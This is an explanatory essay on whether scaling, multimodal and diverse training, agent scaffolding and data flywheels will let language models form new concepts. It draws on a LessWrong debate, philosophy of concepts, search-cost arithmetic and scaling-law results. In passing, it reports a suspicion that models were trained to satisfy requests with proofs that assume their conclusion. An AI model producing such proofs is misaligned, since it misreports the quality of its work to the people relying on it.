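# Whether scale, diverse training, scaffolding and data flywheels will give AI human-level novel thinking

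## The question and the methods it concerns

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write text. They can already do much of the routine work of programmers, mathematicians and writers. People who forecast the future of AI disagree sharply about whether these models can also think up something new. Novel thinking here means producing, at the level of capable humans, ideas, questions, methods or concepts that the thinker could not simply have copied.

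A short exchange from early 2025 contains most of the disagreement. It took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a 2023 essay by the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The essay's main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably will not arrive very soon. Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean something that transforms the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it has learned to build powerful artifacts. A machine that could not form new ideas would not meet this definition, even if it did well on exams.

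After commenters pressed for an example of something that language models would fail to do, the thread turned to whether an AI can come up with novel concepts. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, replied that novel concepts were probably the wrong thing to look for. He thought that creativity is mostly a matter of combining concepts, and that very smart people are better at it for three reasons. They have more raw mental power, so they work faster and can handle more complexity at a time. They have better concepts to combine, including some that help them form new ones. They also search more efficiently, so they reach useful combinations sooner, partly because they know the subject and partly because of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and changing course when it is going badly.

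Arnold wrote that current models had basically all the tools on this list that a moderately smart human has. He thought their metacognitive loop was too weak, so they often failed to notice when they were doing a "fake/dumb version of things", and that they did not persist with plans over long periods. They had some of each ability, but not enough "to get over some hump". He could not see what would still be missing after "a ton of training on a ton of diverse, multimodal tasks", plus scaffolding and a data flywheel.

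That last sentence is the sufficiency argument, which holds that scale, diverse training, scaffolding and data flywheels will together close the gap to human-level novel thinking. The argument allows for some human invention. In a separate comment from about the same time, Raemon expected a couple more innovations on the level of attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, but none that would require a deep understanding of intelligence. He thought building the right training sets would be annoyingly hard but not "genius-level hard". He conceded that no AI had yet discovered a significant novel insight, and he was not confident about dates, because the remaining engineering might take a while or the money might run out first.

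Benson-Tilsen replied briefly that differences between people reveal less about intelligence than Arnold supposed. He added that all or nearly all children have nearly all of what matters, and that adults fail to appreciate how much a child does in constructing its world. He responded to the claim that models already have the tools by asking, "Why on Earth do you think this?" He compared himself to a subject in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a roomful of actors insists that the shorter of two lines is the longer, except that in his case the people on the street and his housemates all insist on it too. He referred Arnold to the essay for what training, scaffolding and a flywheel would leave out.

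The essay has a section on arguments of the form "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play, continual learning or AIs doing AI research. Benson-Tilsen makes two objections to them. First, the absence of a visible obstacle isn't enough to make X work; someone has to have worked out how to do it. Second, a working example of X may be a much weaker version of what people have in mind. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that self-play can generate endless practice at rising difficulty. What evolution and children do can also be called self-play, but it is far richer in structure, and success with board games does not put that richer kind within reach.

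The concept-generation objection behind this is that the four methods do not address a basic deficit in forming new concepts. Concept generation here means forming a new concept and reshaping it in response to new cases, rather than applying or combining existing concepts. Benson-Tilsen grants that a language model's concepts combine in new ways and support new deductions, but he denies that they grow.

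Arnold and Benson-Tilsen disagree about what originality consists of. If a new concept is a well-chosen combination of old ones, then a machine with many concepts and a good search procedure already has most of what it needs to be original. They also start from different comparisons. Arnold asks what separates a brilliant adult from an ordinary one, while Benson-Tilsen asks what every four-year-old has. Explaining the differences between people may not explain the abilities they share, just as listing the differences in tuning between two cars of the same make would not tell anyone how to build an engine.

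Benson-Tilsen and Arnold also interpret the models' performance differently. When a person talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can safely infer that the person has a working feel for the objects being discussed. Benson-Tilsen holds that this inference fails for language models, because their developers have optimised them for short, easily scored tasks with many examples. Arnold's statement that the models have "basically all the tools" relies on some version of the inference.

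The objection allows that AI will be useful. Benson-Tilsen wrote that he would be surprised if AI, broadly understood, did not eliminate some millions of jobs within ten years. He expects AI to advance gradually from short tasks with clear feedback towards long, unusual ones. He thinks brute force can slightly extend the range of tasks AI can do at any given time, but does little to sustain that progress.

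### How the methods work

Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma, a smaller statement used to prove a larger theorem. The lemma is that every network of points and lines of a certain kind has a certain property. Nobody has proved it, and she gives it to a model.

**Pretraining** gives a language model most of its knowledge. The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program adjusts each weight slightly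 in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the network picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Scaling up means doing all this with more weights, more text and more computing power.

Models can learn more from pretraining than anyone planned. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay on how far such models can reason, notes that models trained mostly on English turned out to be able to translate between languages, which its author knew of nobody having predicted. For the lemma, pretraining supplies the definitions, the standard theorems about networks and the style of thousands of published proofs. It does little to favor correct proofs over false ones, because it penalizes improbable text and a false proof can be very probable.

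**Multimodal training** adds images, sound or video. In a common design, software cuts a picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same format that the model uses for tokens, so the model can process a page of text and its diagrams as one sequence. The mathematician can then photograph her blackboard and ask about the network she has drawn. Arnold also wanted the tasks to be diverse. Developers might train a model to repair programs, plan journeys, read charts and run simulated experiments, hoping that habits such as giving up on a dead end will carry over to other work, including the lemma.

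**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** comes after pretraining and uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say sixteen, each with its full reasoning. A verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an output is good, marks each attempt 1 or 0. In a simple version, the training program subtracts the average mark from each mark. If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in successful attempts more probable and that in failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write out the good reasoning in advance, but the model has to produce it at least once before training can strengthen it.

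In mathematics the verifier can be a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. A model trained on thousands of provable theorems attempts the lemma with better methods, such as trying small cases first. The lemma could also serve as a training problem, but if all sixteen attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt counts for 0, and the model learns nothing from that round.

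Much intellectual work also has no automatic checker. Thane Ruthenis, a sceptic about current methods, asserts in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that abilities gained from this kind of training do not generalise to domains without easily verifiable rewards. The sufficiency argument depends on at least some of these abilities generalising to such domains.

**Agents and scaffolding** let a model take actions without changing its weights. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts, checking steps or other copies of itself to work with.

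To work on the lemma, an agent might write a short program that tests every network of up to ten points and find no counterexample. It might then submit a draft proof to Lean, get an error at line 40, record the failed approach in a notes file and start again. Meanwhile, a dozen copies could be trying other routes while another checks their drafts for mistakes.

Much of the interest in this comes from the way errors compound over long tasks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes an argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken about a model that gets each step wrong 5% of the time. If a task has fifteen steps and all of them have to be right, the model succeeds only about 46% of the time (0.95^15). A better model improves those odds, and so does scaffolding that catches a bad step and has the agent redo it.

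Early scaffolds such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran a language model in a loop of self-assigned tasks, had nevertheless led to little by the middle of 2024. The same essay gives trouble with planning and novelty as the most likely reason. But it also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, got very good results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorised solutions, by using OpenAI's GPT-4o with a Python interpreter.

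In **a data flywheel**, one model produces output, a verifier filters it, and developers train a better model on what passes. The new model's output then starts the next round. The mathematician's model might state thousands of easier variants of her lemma, with extra assumptions or smaller networks, and prove the ones it can. Lean rejects the invalid proofs. A new model trained on the valid ones may be able to prove variants that the old model couldn't, and those proofs go into the following round. If this progress continues, a later model will prove the original lemma. Reinforcement learning is already a small, fast loop of this kind, but a flywheel keeps the data so that any later model can learn from it.

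How much all this helps depends on what the lemma requires. It may follow from a combination of known results that nobody has thought to try. Benson-Tilsen calls such work, which can be done by manipulating existing concepts, the algebraic part of a problem, and he expects AI to do very impressive things with it. But every manageable proof may instead depend on a kind of object that no mathematician has yet defined. Arnold's account implies that enough of the same search, with better self-monitoring, will assemble the definition from existing building blocks. Benson-Tilsen doubts that it will, at least regularly. It is hard to tell beforehand which case applies, and he admits that he could be wrong about how algebraic any given problem is.

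Today's models are far ahead of those the two of them had in mind in early 2025. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder successor to the ARC puzzles. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and it has solved well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation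 had been open since the late 1970s.

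## Whether new concepts are combinations of old ones

The mathematician's lemma may need an object that nobody has defined. Arnold expects a good enough search to assemble the definition from existing parts, and he is right in the sense that any definition consists of words that already have meanings. But that is also true of the definitions of gravity and natural selection, and nobody found those by recombining words at random.

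Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Shakespeare did when he described sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Exploratory creativity finds something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening, within an established style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have thoughts the old ones excluded. After Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music have a home key, composers could write things that would earlier have counted as mistakes.

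Arnold's account easily covers combination and exploration. It can be extended to transformation too, because a thinker can search through sets of rules as well as through the moves that one set allows. Schoenberg only dropped a rule, which is a simple operation, but it was hard to know which rule to drop.

Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses an old puzzle to illustrate such a change in mathematics. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a plain eight-by-eight board after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A solver who only places dominoes can fail for a very long time, and each failure rules out just one arrangement. If the solver instead colours the squares like a chessboard, every domino must cover one dark square and one light one. The two missing corners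 had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work.

Asvin G., a mathematician, defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous, changes which moves the solver tries first. An explicit concept adds a move that the solver's language lacked. "Count the colours" is such a move, and getting better at placing dominoes does not lead to it.

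Arnold could still argue that the puzzle supports his account, because colours, counting and the advice to look for something that every move leaves unchanged are all old ideas. The solver has to combine them, which is hard, but this is the kind of difficulty his account describes.

### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

Philosophers argued about this in children long before anyone argued about it in language models. Jerry Fodor claimed in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a new basic concept. Suppose a child hears an invented word that applies to red squares. According to Fodor, the child guesses what the word means and tests the guess against examples. To guess "red squares", the child must already have the concepts of red and square. This works for compound concepts, but a basic concept has no parts from which to build the guess. To guess that a word means "red",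 the child must already have the concept it is supposed to be learning.

Fodor concluded that basic concepts cannot be learned. He also thought very few everyday concepts have proper definitions, so most would have to be basic. For a time he accepted the awkward consequence that people are, in some sense, born with the concept of a carburettor.

If he was right, everyone, including Einstein, learns only by recombining concepts they already have, so we can't fault a machine for doing the same. This helps Arnold less than it seems to, because a machine that started with a more limited set of basic concepts than a newborn has would never make up the difference by combining them.

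The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with an account of how children come to understand numbers. Toddlers first learn "one, two, three, four" as a kind of rhyme, with the words in order but without meaning. They can also keep track of three or four objects at a time and have a rough sense of larger amounts. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point they notice that the next word in the rhyme goes with a set with one more thing in it. They can then work out what "seven" means, although nothing they started with could represent exactly seven. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, children first learn the words as placeholders and later give them meaning.

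A follower of Fodor can answer that noticing the parallel is another guess, and that the child must already have had the concepts it uses, "next" and "one more". This argument is hard to fault logically. A handful of basic operations can define every function a computer can calculate, so a mind with those operations could in principle express exact numbers, primes and the rules of chess. But it would contain these concepts only in the way the alphabet contains the works of Shakespeare. Carey's account is about how a child gets to "exactly seven" within a few years, and the placeholders matter a great deal for that.

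Language models can likewise express any concept that a program can capture, because they can write programs. Anything definable is a combination in some language, and Benson-Tilsen can accept this without giving up any claim he cares about. He and Arnold disagree about how a thinker finds the useful combinations and how much effort that takes.

### The closure of human knowledge

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends something close to Arnold's view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen that followed a live debate between them. He borrows an audience member's phrase, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which means everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. For example, a chemist's measurement and a statistician's theorem may together imply something that neither of them knows, because nobody has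 read both papers. A model that had memorised the whole library could in principle work towards this closure by writing out its reasoning, adding each conclusion to what it knows and reasoning again.

Demski adds an "inductive closure", which also includes whatever a system could infer by generalising. The system finds patterns in the known facts, deduces what follows from those patterns, generalises from the results, and so on. As evidence that models can do some of this, he cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model on the inputs and outputs of a Python function without showing it the function's code, and the model could sometimes write the code. For instance, given the pairs 2 and 7, 3 and 10, and 10 and 31, it might come up with "multiply by three and add one", a rule that no training document had stated.

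Demski thinks even the deductive closure is a high enough ceiling to be dangerous. He did not think the models he was using came near it. They worked well as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he asked for something that wasn't quite in the textbooks, and their proofs of new theorems tended to assume the conclusion. He suspected that training had taught them to satisfy the request even if that meant giving a bad proof. Models have since become far better at proving things, so his examples are now less useful than his idea of the ceiling.

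The Python experiment didn't impress Benson-Tilsen. He thought it showed a model attaching a label to mental elements it already had, which in his view isn't the important part of learning a concept. Demski complained that this was like a god-of-the-gaps argument, where each success moves the line to whatever hasn't been done yet. Benson-Tilsen is surely right about this experiment, since any model that can program can already multiply and add. But nearly every experiment with a definite answer will have the same weakness. The experimenters must have the concept themselves to mark the answer, and if people have it, it's probably in the model's training data unless someone has carefully kept it out.

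Demski's closures have a different problem, which is that they are too large. Nearly all of modern mathematics follows from a short list of axioms about sets, so the deductive closure of what mathematicians knew in 1930 would contain almost every theorem that anyone proves in the next hundred years. New definitions do not enlarge it, because a mathematician can always replace a defined word with its definition and get the same theorem in a longer form.

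Replacing defined terms with their definitions can make a proof vastly longer. Suppose that each of fifty definitions uses the previous one twice. Written out in full, the fiftieth contains 2^50 copies of the original term, or about a million billion. Nobody could read a proof in that form, let alone find one. So a result can be inside the closure and still be impossible in practice to find without the right definitions. Demski knows that current models fall short of the closure, but his case rests on the expectation that bigger models and better training will keep narrowing the gap. He expects that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions while reasoning to keep improving.

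Asvin G. has doubts on this point because a language model's concepts stay fixed during any single stretch of reasoning, as a chess player's do during a game. This claim is safer for the model's weights, which don't change while it works, than for the model as a whole. The model can write a definition into its own notes and use it on the next line, which looks a lot like adding an explicit concept. It is less clear whether the model can use its new definition as fluently as one it met ten thousand times in training. One reason to worry, which Asvin G. gives, is that people become fluent with a concept through many examples and hardly ever by memorising the formal rule.

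### What Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes a model's concepts as fixed and partial. A partial concept works in the situations the training data covered but fails somewhere beyond them. Someone who understands levers can see one in an oar, a door handle or, more loosely, a bank loan. Benson-Tilsen expects that beyond some point, well within the range humans can manage, a trained model can't recognise or use a new analogy. More training gives the model more partial concepts, but he doesn't think it would lead the model to rework the ones it has, even if training by roughly the same method never stopped.

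The concept of number is an example of reforging. For centuries, a number was an answer to "how many?" or "how much?", and numbers came in order of size. Then algebraists found that they could solve equations by calculating with the square root of −1, which has no place in that order. They had to decide which parts of their concept of number to keep, and they changed its meaning by keeping the rules of arithmetic and giving up the ordering. In hindsight, the new concept is the old one with one property removed, but nobody at the time had a list of properties to choose from.

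Benson-Tilsen says the missing ability is coming up with "originary" ideas, meaning ideas that their holder worked out rather than copied, whether or not somebody else had them first. Novel ideas are a minority of originary ideas. (Boden likewise distinguished ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new to history.) His example is a child who learns about chairs mainly by working out that some objects are for sitting on, rather than by copying the concept from adults, and who attaches the word "chair" afterwards. He thinks children do most of their learning this way and language models do not. Demski thinks that models do a little of it and will do more as they grow.

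Under this distinction, a machine that rediscovered a theorem from 1850 without having read about it would show the ability Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Applying a known trick to a new problem might not show that ability, even if journals published the result.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a model can read nearly everything and still not pick up the ability, because hardly anyone writes down how they think. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have described their thinking, but most publish a cleaned-up proof and leave out the false starts, the half-ideas they dropped after a few seconds and the hunches they used to decide what to drop. They couldn't record most of this if they tried, because they can't observe it in themselves. A model trained on the finished proofs therefore gets the steps without the thinking that connects them.

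This argument is strong for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs no written record of good thinking. A model could learn to drop bad ideas from its own false starts, without ever having read a description of that skill. Benson-Tilsen's deeper doubt is about cases where no attempt succeeds and no verifier could tell if one did. Demski identified this as a likely crux of their disagreement. He thinks near-future models and training data can represent the important parts of thinking well enough for training to find them, and Benson-Tilsen sees no good reason to believe it.

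Benson-Tilsen also describes how a thinker works on the parts of a problem that are not algebraic. The thinker invents many concepts to understand some material, and these concepts then become the material for another round. For example, a mathematician studying symmetries invents the concept of a group, then studies groups themselves, and then studies the maps between groups. Benson-Tilsen thinks human mathematics is a big mixture of this process and algebraic work.

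Nobody has a way to measure how algebraic a problem is, so when a machine solves one, a sceptic can always conclude that it was more algebraic than it looked. Benson-Tilsen sees this danger, and says that someone with a better feel for mathematics could probably predict such cases better than he can. Until somebody does, calling a problem "algebraic" does more to describe his expectations than to test them.

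### The price of a search

Arnold's view has to account for the number of possible combinations. If a new concept is a group of old ones, the number of groups of size *k* from a stock of *n* concepts is about *n*^*k* divided by *k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. For a thinker with 100,000 concepts, that gives 10^15 divided by 6, or about 1.7 × 10^14, groups of three. A computer that checked a million groups a second would need about 5 years to check them all. There are about 8 × 10^22 groups of five, which would take the same computer 2.6 billion years.

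These figures underestimate the difficulty of the search because they ignore the many ways of joining the same five concepts, but they also overestimate it because no sensible thinker would try every combination. The table shows how long an exhaustive search would take, at a million checks a second, after the searcher has discarded the concepts that don't seem relevant.

| Concepts left to choose from | Time for all groups of three | Time for all groups of five |
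|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 years | 2.6 billion years |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 95 days |
| 100 | 0.2 seconds | 75 seconds |

A searcher who can tell which hundred concepts matter finishes within a minute and a half. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the hundred, which is the "efficient search" that Arnold emphasizes. Language models are clearly good at some of this, because pretraining gives them a sense of which ideas go together. But that sense comes from ideas people have already combined, so it will be least reliable for a combination that looks irrelevant to everyone until it works, as colouring does to someone trying to place dominoes.

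Naming intermediate concepts shortens the search even more. If the goal is a particular group of five concepts, and three of them already make a useful concept by themselves, the searcher can find those three in at most 5 years and name the result. It then has to add only two more concepts, and checking all of the roughly 5 billion pairs takes 83 minutes. The whole search takes about 5 years instead of 2.6 billion. Every intermediate concept does the same job as a placeholder in Carey's number rhyme or a definition in a long proof. However, the searcher must recognise that the group of three is worth keeping before it has found the group of five that would prove it.

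*How are scientific concepts birthed?* turns one of the most famous conceptual changes in physics into a search of this kind.

The 2026 paper starts from the historian John Norton's account of how Einstein came to think that time is relative. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had used a quantity called local time, *t*′ = *t* − *ux*/*c*², where *u* is a speed, *x* a position and *c* the speed of light. Lorentz treated it as a mathematical convenience with no physical meaning, but he could use it to derive the slight shift in the direction of starlight that the Earth's motion produces. Astronomers observe that shift, so Einstein could reason backwards that local time, which depends on speed, might be real too.

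The paper represents this reasoning with two labels, "artificial" and "empirical", and rules for carrying a label across an equation. A program then has to find the right sequence of eight steps. The paper compares three search methods over 150 runs. A method that updates probabilities during the search did best when given hints about which steps to try. Without the hints, that method and plain enumeration rarely succeeded, even when allowed to search extensively, while a version guided by a neural network did much better.

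This gives Arnold some support, because it makes a celebrated new concept look like a short recombination of old ones. But the researchers supplied Lorentz's formula, the two labels, the rules and the result to reach. In the table's terms, they had narrowed 100,000 concepts to a handful before the program started, which Einstein had to do himself.

The arithmetic also generously assumes a million checks a second. Mendeleev's periodic table, another of Asvin G.'s examples, combined just two ideas that chemists already had, atomic weight and families of elements that behave alike. A computer could list every pair from a stock of 100,000 concepts in 83 minutes, and this pair would be one of 5 billion. Recognising its value took longer. Mendeleev used gaps in the table to predict an unknown element and its properties, and chemists found the element, gallium, in 1875, six years after he drew up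 the table.

Benson-Tilsen makes the same point with an example from topology. A topological space is a set of points with just enough structure to define continuity. He says he could write a short script that picks two properties, P and Q, from a long list and prints a definition of the form "a topological space in which any subset that has P also has Q." With 200 properties on the list, the script would instantly print 39,800 definitions. He guesses that some would be both new and useful, but he would not find this very impressive.

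The template can produce useful definitions. If P is "finite" and Q is "closed", the script prints a standard condition that students meet in a first course on topology. If P is "compact" instead, it prints another condition that mathematicians have named and studied. So some respectable human concepts do have this form, which supports Arnold's view. But the script can't separate them from the thousands of empty or pointless definitions around them, and mathematicians first had to invent "compact", which took decades.

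The script also exposes a gap in Benson-Tilsen's terminology. He holds that every novel idea is originary, yet no one would say that the script had worked anything out, so he must mean more by an idea than its definition. This fits his description elsewhere of most concepts as big things, "smeared out" over a long intellectual history. On this view, having a concept means being able to do many things with it, and no list of definitions will provide that ability.

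It also explains why a new concept's worth is so hard to check. When Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, he replaced the city with points and connecting lines and counted the lines at each point. This settled the question about bridges neatly, but its larger value appeared only when mathematicians asked questions about points and lines that made no sense for bridges. For example, when such a network is drawn on a sphere and divides the surface into simple patches, the number of points minus lines plus patches is always 2. On a surface with *g* holes it is 2 − 2*g*, so a person can find out how many holes a surface has by counting. No verifier available when Euler solved the puzzle could have measured this later value of his concept.

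### Results that would change Benson-Tilsen's mind

Commenters repeatedly asked Benson-Tilsen what a language model would have to do to make him expect AGI sooner. He eventually gave three answers. A model might independently come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found about as interesting and relevant as human ones. It might do insightful science on its own. Or it might match then-current models after training on several hundred times less data.

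Ben Pace, another LessWrong member, took Benson-Tilsen to be implying that within three years no language model would produce a new and useful concept that caught on in an existing field, perhaps meaning that more than 10% of the people in the field used it. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, though he expected some weak edge cases in which a model had helped a bit. He would be really alarmed if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them.

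He similarly wrote that it would be "pretty crazy" if a language model had been the first to think of one of the standard mathematical notions of curvature. He also considered a commenter's proposal for a system that had never seen any human mathematics and had to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, starting from the axioms of set theory. He would be amazed if it solved more than 95% of the problems, because it would probably have had to reinvent most of the definitions that mathematicians use. He would be much less sure if it solved 25%, because a quarter of the problems might happen to need few new concepts, and he didn't trust himself to say which ones.

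He has good reason to care about quantity. A single success might come from a problem that was more algebraic than it looked, or from a script that happened to print a useful line. A steady supply of good concepts across many subjects would be much harder to explain in these ways.

He later softened his position a little. After a conversation with an acquaintance, he wrote that models might plausibly show "some degree of impoverished / partial originary" concept formation, and so occasionally produce a new concept. He reasoned that some aspects of forming concepts might allow faster feedback than he had assumed. His overall view hardly changed, and he would still be surprised if AI produced large numbers of concepts as interesting and useful to people as human ones. But the revised view is harder to test, because it allows for an occasional good concept from a machine, which would have counted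 at least slightly against the original.

Benson-Tilsen objects to naming tests, and some of his complaints are fair. Good benchmarks have short tasks, clear scoring and many similar items, and he thinks these features make a task a poor indicator of general intelligence. People can also meet the letter of a criterion without serving its purpose. Someone could satisfy the criterion about training data by copying an existing model's weights and announcing that the copy needed no data. If Benson-Tilsen objected, they would accuse him of moving the goalposts. He points out that people constantly rely on judgments they could not turn into a bet, as a jury does when it decides what a defendant intended.

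A jury does hear both sides and return a verdict, though, whereas other people can't check a forecast that rests on one person's sense of what understanding looks like. The comparison with a human scientist is the most usable thing he has offered. Mathematicians or scientists would have to judge the concepts, and it may take some years to see which ones they keep using. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts from models' reasoning and building theories on them. But he has left himself some room by allowing that "a concept that mathematicians find interesting" might prove to be as loose a category as "a program", with easy examples that reveal little about the hard ones.

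## What larger and more varied training adds

One result that would change Benson-Tilsen's mind is a model that matches its predecessors after training on several hundred times less data. Developers have mostly used more data instead. They had good reason to, because they can use a simple formula to estimate how much a bigger model or more training text will improve pretraining.

### The scaling formula

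The formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, the average penalty of −log *p* per token. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The term with *N* is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants the researchers estimated from the 400 models.

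They put *E* at about 1.69, which means a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of about 18%. They put *α* at about 0.34 and *β* at about 0.28. These exponents are small, so halving the size term takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Earlier researchers had recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on a wide range of tests. The table shows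 what the formula gives for both models and for an imaginary model of infinite size.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Infinitely large model | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.16 | 1.85 |

The 20-to-1 rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes of the original models were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but they got about 20 tokens per weight whichever interpretation they used. Developers now often ignore the rule, though, because it doesn't account for the cost of running a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than the rule recommends so that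 the finished models are cheap to use. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report that such models are usually trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight.

The formula also assumes that developers can always get more text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. After five years at those rates, developers would have a thousand times the computing power but only 16% more text. This is one reason so much effort has moved to reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover.

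### Better prediction without better concepts

Loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them depend on a deep idea. Suppose that a million tokens of text include one where the writer uses a concept the model lacks. If the model acquires the concept and raises its probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.69, which lowers the average loss by only about 0.000004. Predicting commas slightly better would lower the average more, because commas are far more common.

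The obvious reply is that once a model has learned to predict easy tokens, such as commas, it can improve only on the hard ones, and to predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof it must be able to do some of the mathematics. This is a good argument, and it probably explains why pretraining has produced so many unplanned abilities. But pretraining still produces a model that predicts what people would write. In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski accepts that pretraining alone can't take a model beyond whatever people can produce in large quantities, and he relies on later kinds of training to go further.

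Small experiments show that more varied training data can improve a model's loss without improving a more abstract ability that the loss was supposed to stand for. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used recordings of the language around individual children, keeping the training text at 100,000 words and varying how many children it came from. With more children, the models got better at predicting language they had not seen, but their scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend. These models are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6.

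In another test, researchers give a model examples that fit two rules equally well, then sentences on which the rules conflict, to see which rule it learned. One rule might be that "the" comes before "a", and the other that the main verb ends in "-ing". *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that most models trained on a child-sized amount of text follow the word-order rule, which requires no grasp of grammar. Both rules fit the original examples perfectly, so the training did not favour the grammatical one.

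In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) and the discussion below it, Cole Wyeth, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, argued that a person who knew as much as the big models would have made many discoveries, so the models' failure to make any suggested that they lacked some kind of mental ability altogether. A commenter, AnthonyC, replied that most people never make a discovery either, and that nobody had yet given a model the years of individual guidance that turn a talented student into a researcher. Wyeth also said that a true and reasonably interesting theoretical paper with a model as its main contributor would completely change his mind. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP easily meet that standard. His comparison still has some force, though, since a person who had read everything would presumably have found the proofs with far less computing power.

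### What carries over from games and puzzles

Arnold was counting on training being more varied as well as larger. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of research on language models, cites a commentary by Lampinen on how much less diverse internet text is than a child's experience. If that lack of diversity is the problem, training models on many kinds of tasks should help them with tasks they weren't trained on.

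Training a model in one subject sometimes makes it much better at another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) describes models that were trained with reinforcement learning in one subject and then tested in others. Training on one set of mathematics problems raised the average score on logic puzzles from 9.07% to 24.08%, and training on a different set raised it to 21.13%. The same mathematics training made the models worse at writing code. The researchers suggest that code needs a different style of reasoning.

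Training on games can improve a model's mathematics too. *Play to Generalize* (2025) took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that accepts images, and trained it further using only simple visual games, including Snake, in which the player steers a growing line around a board. The model improved on mathematics problems with diagrams, although the added training included no mathematics. Mixing several games worked better than using one, and the model's general ability with images didn't suffer.

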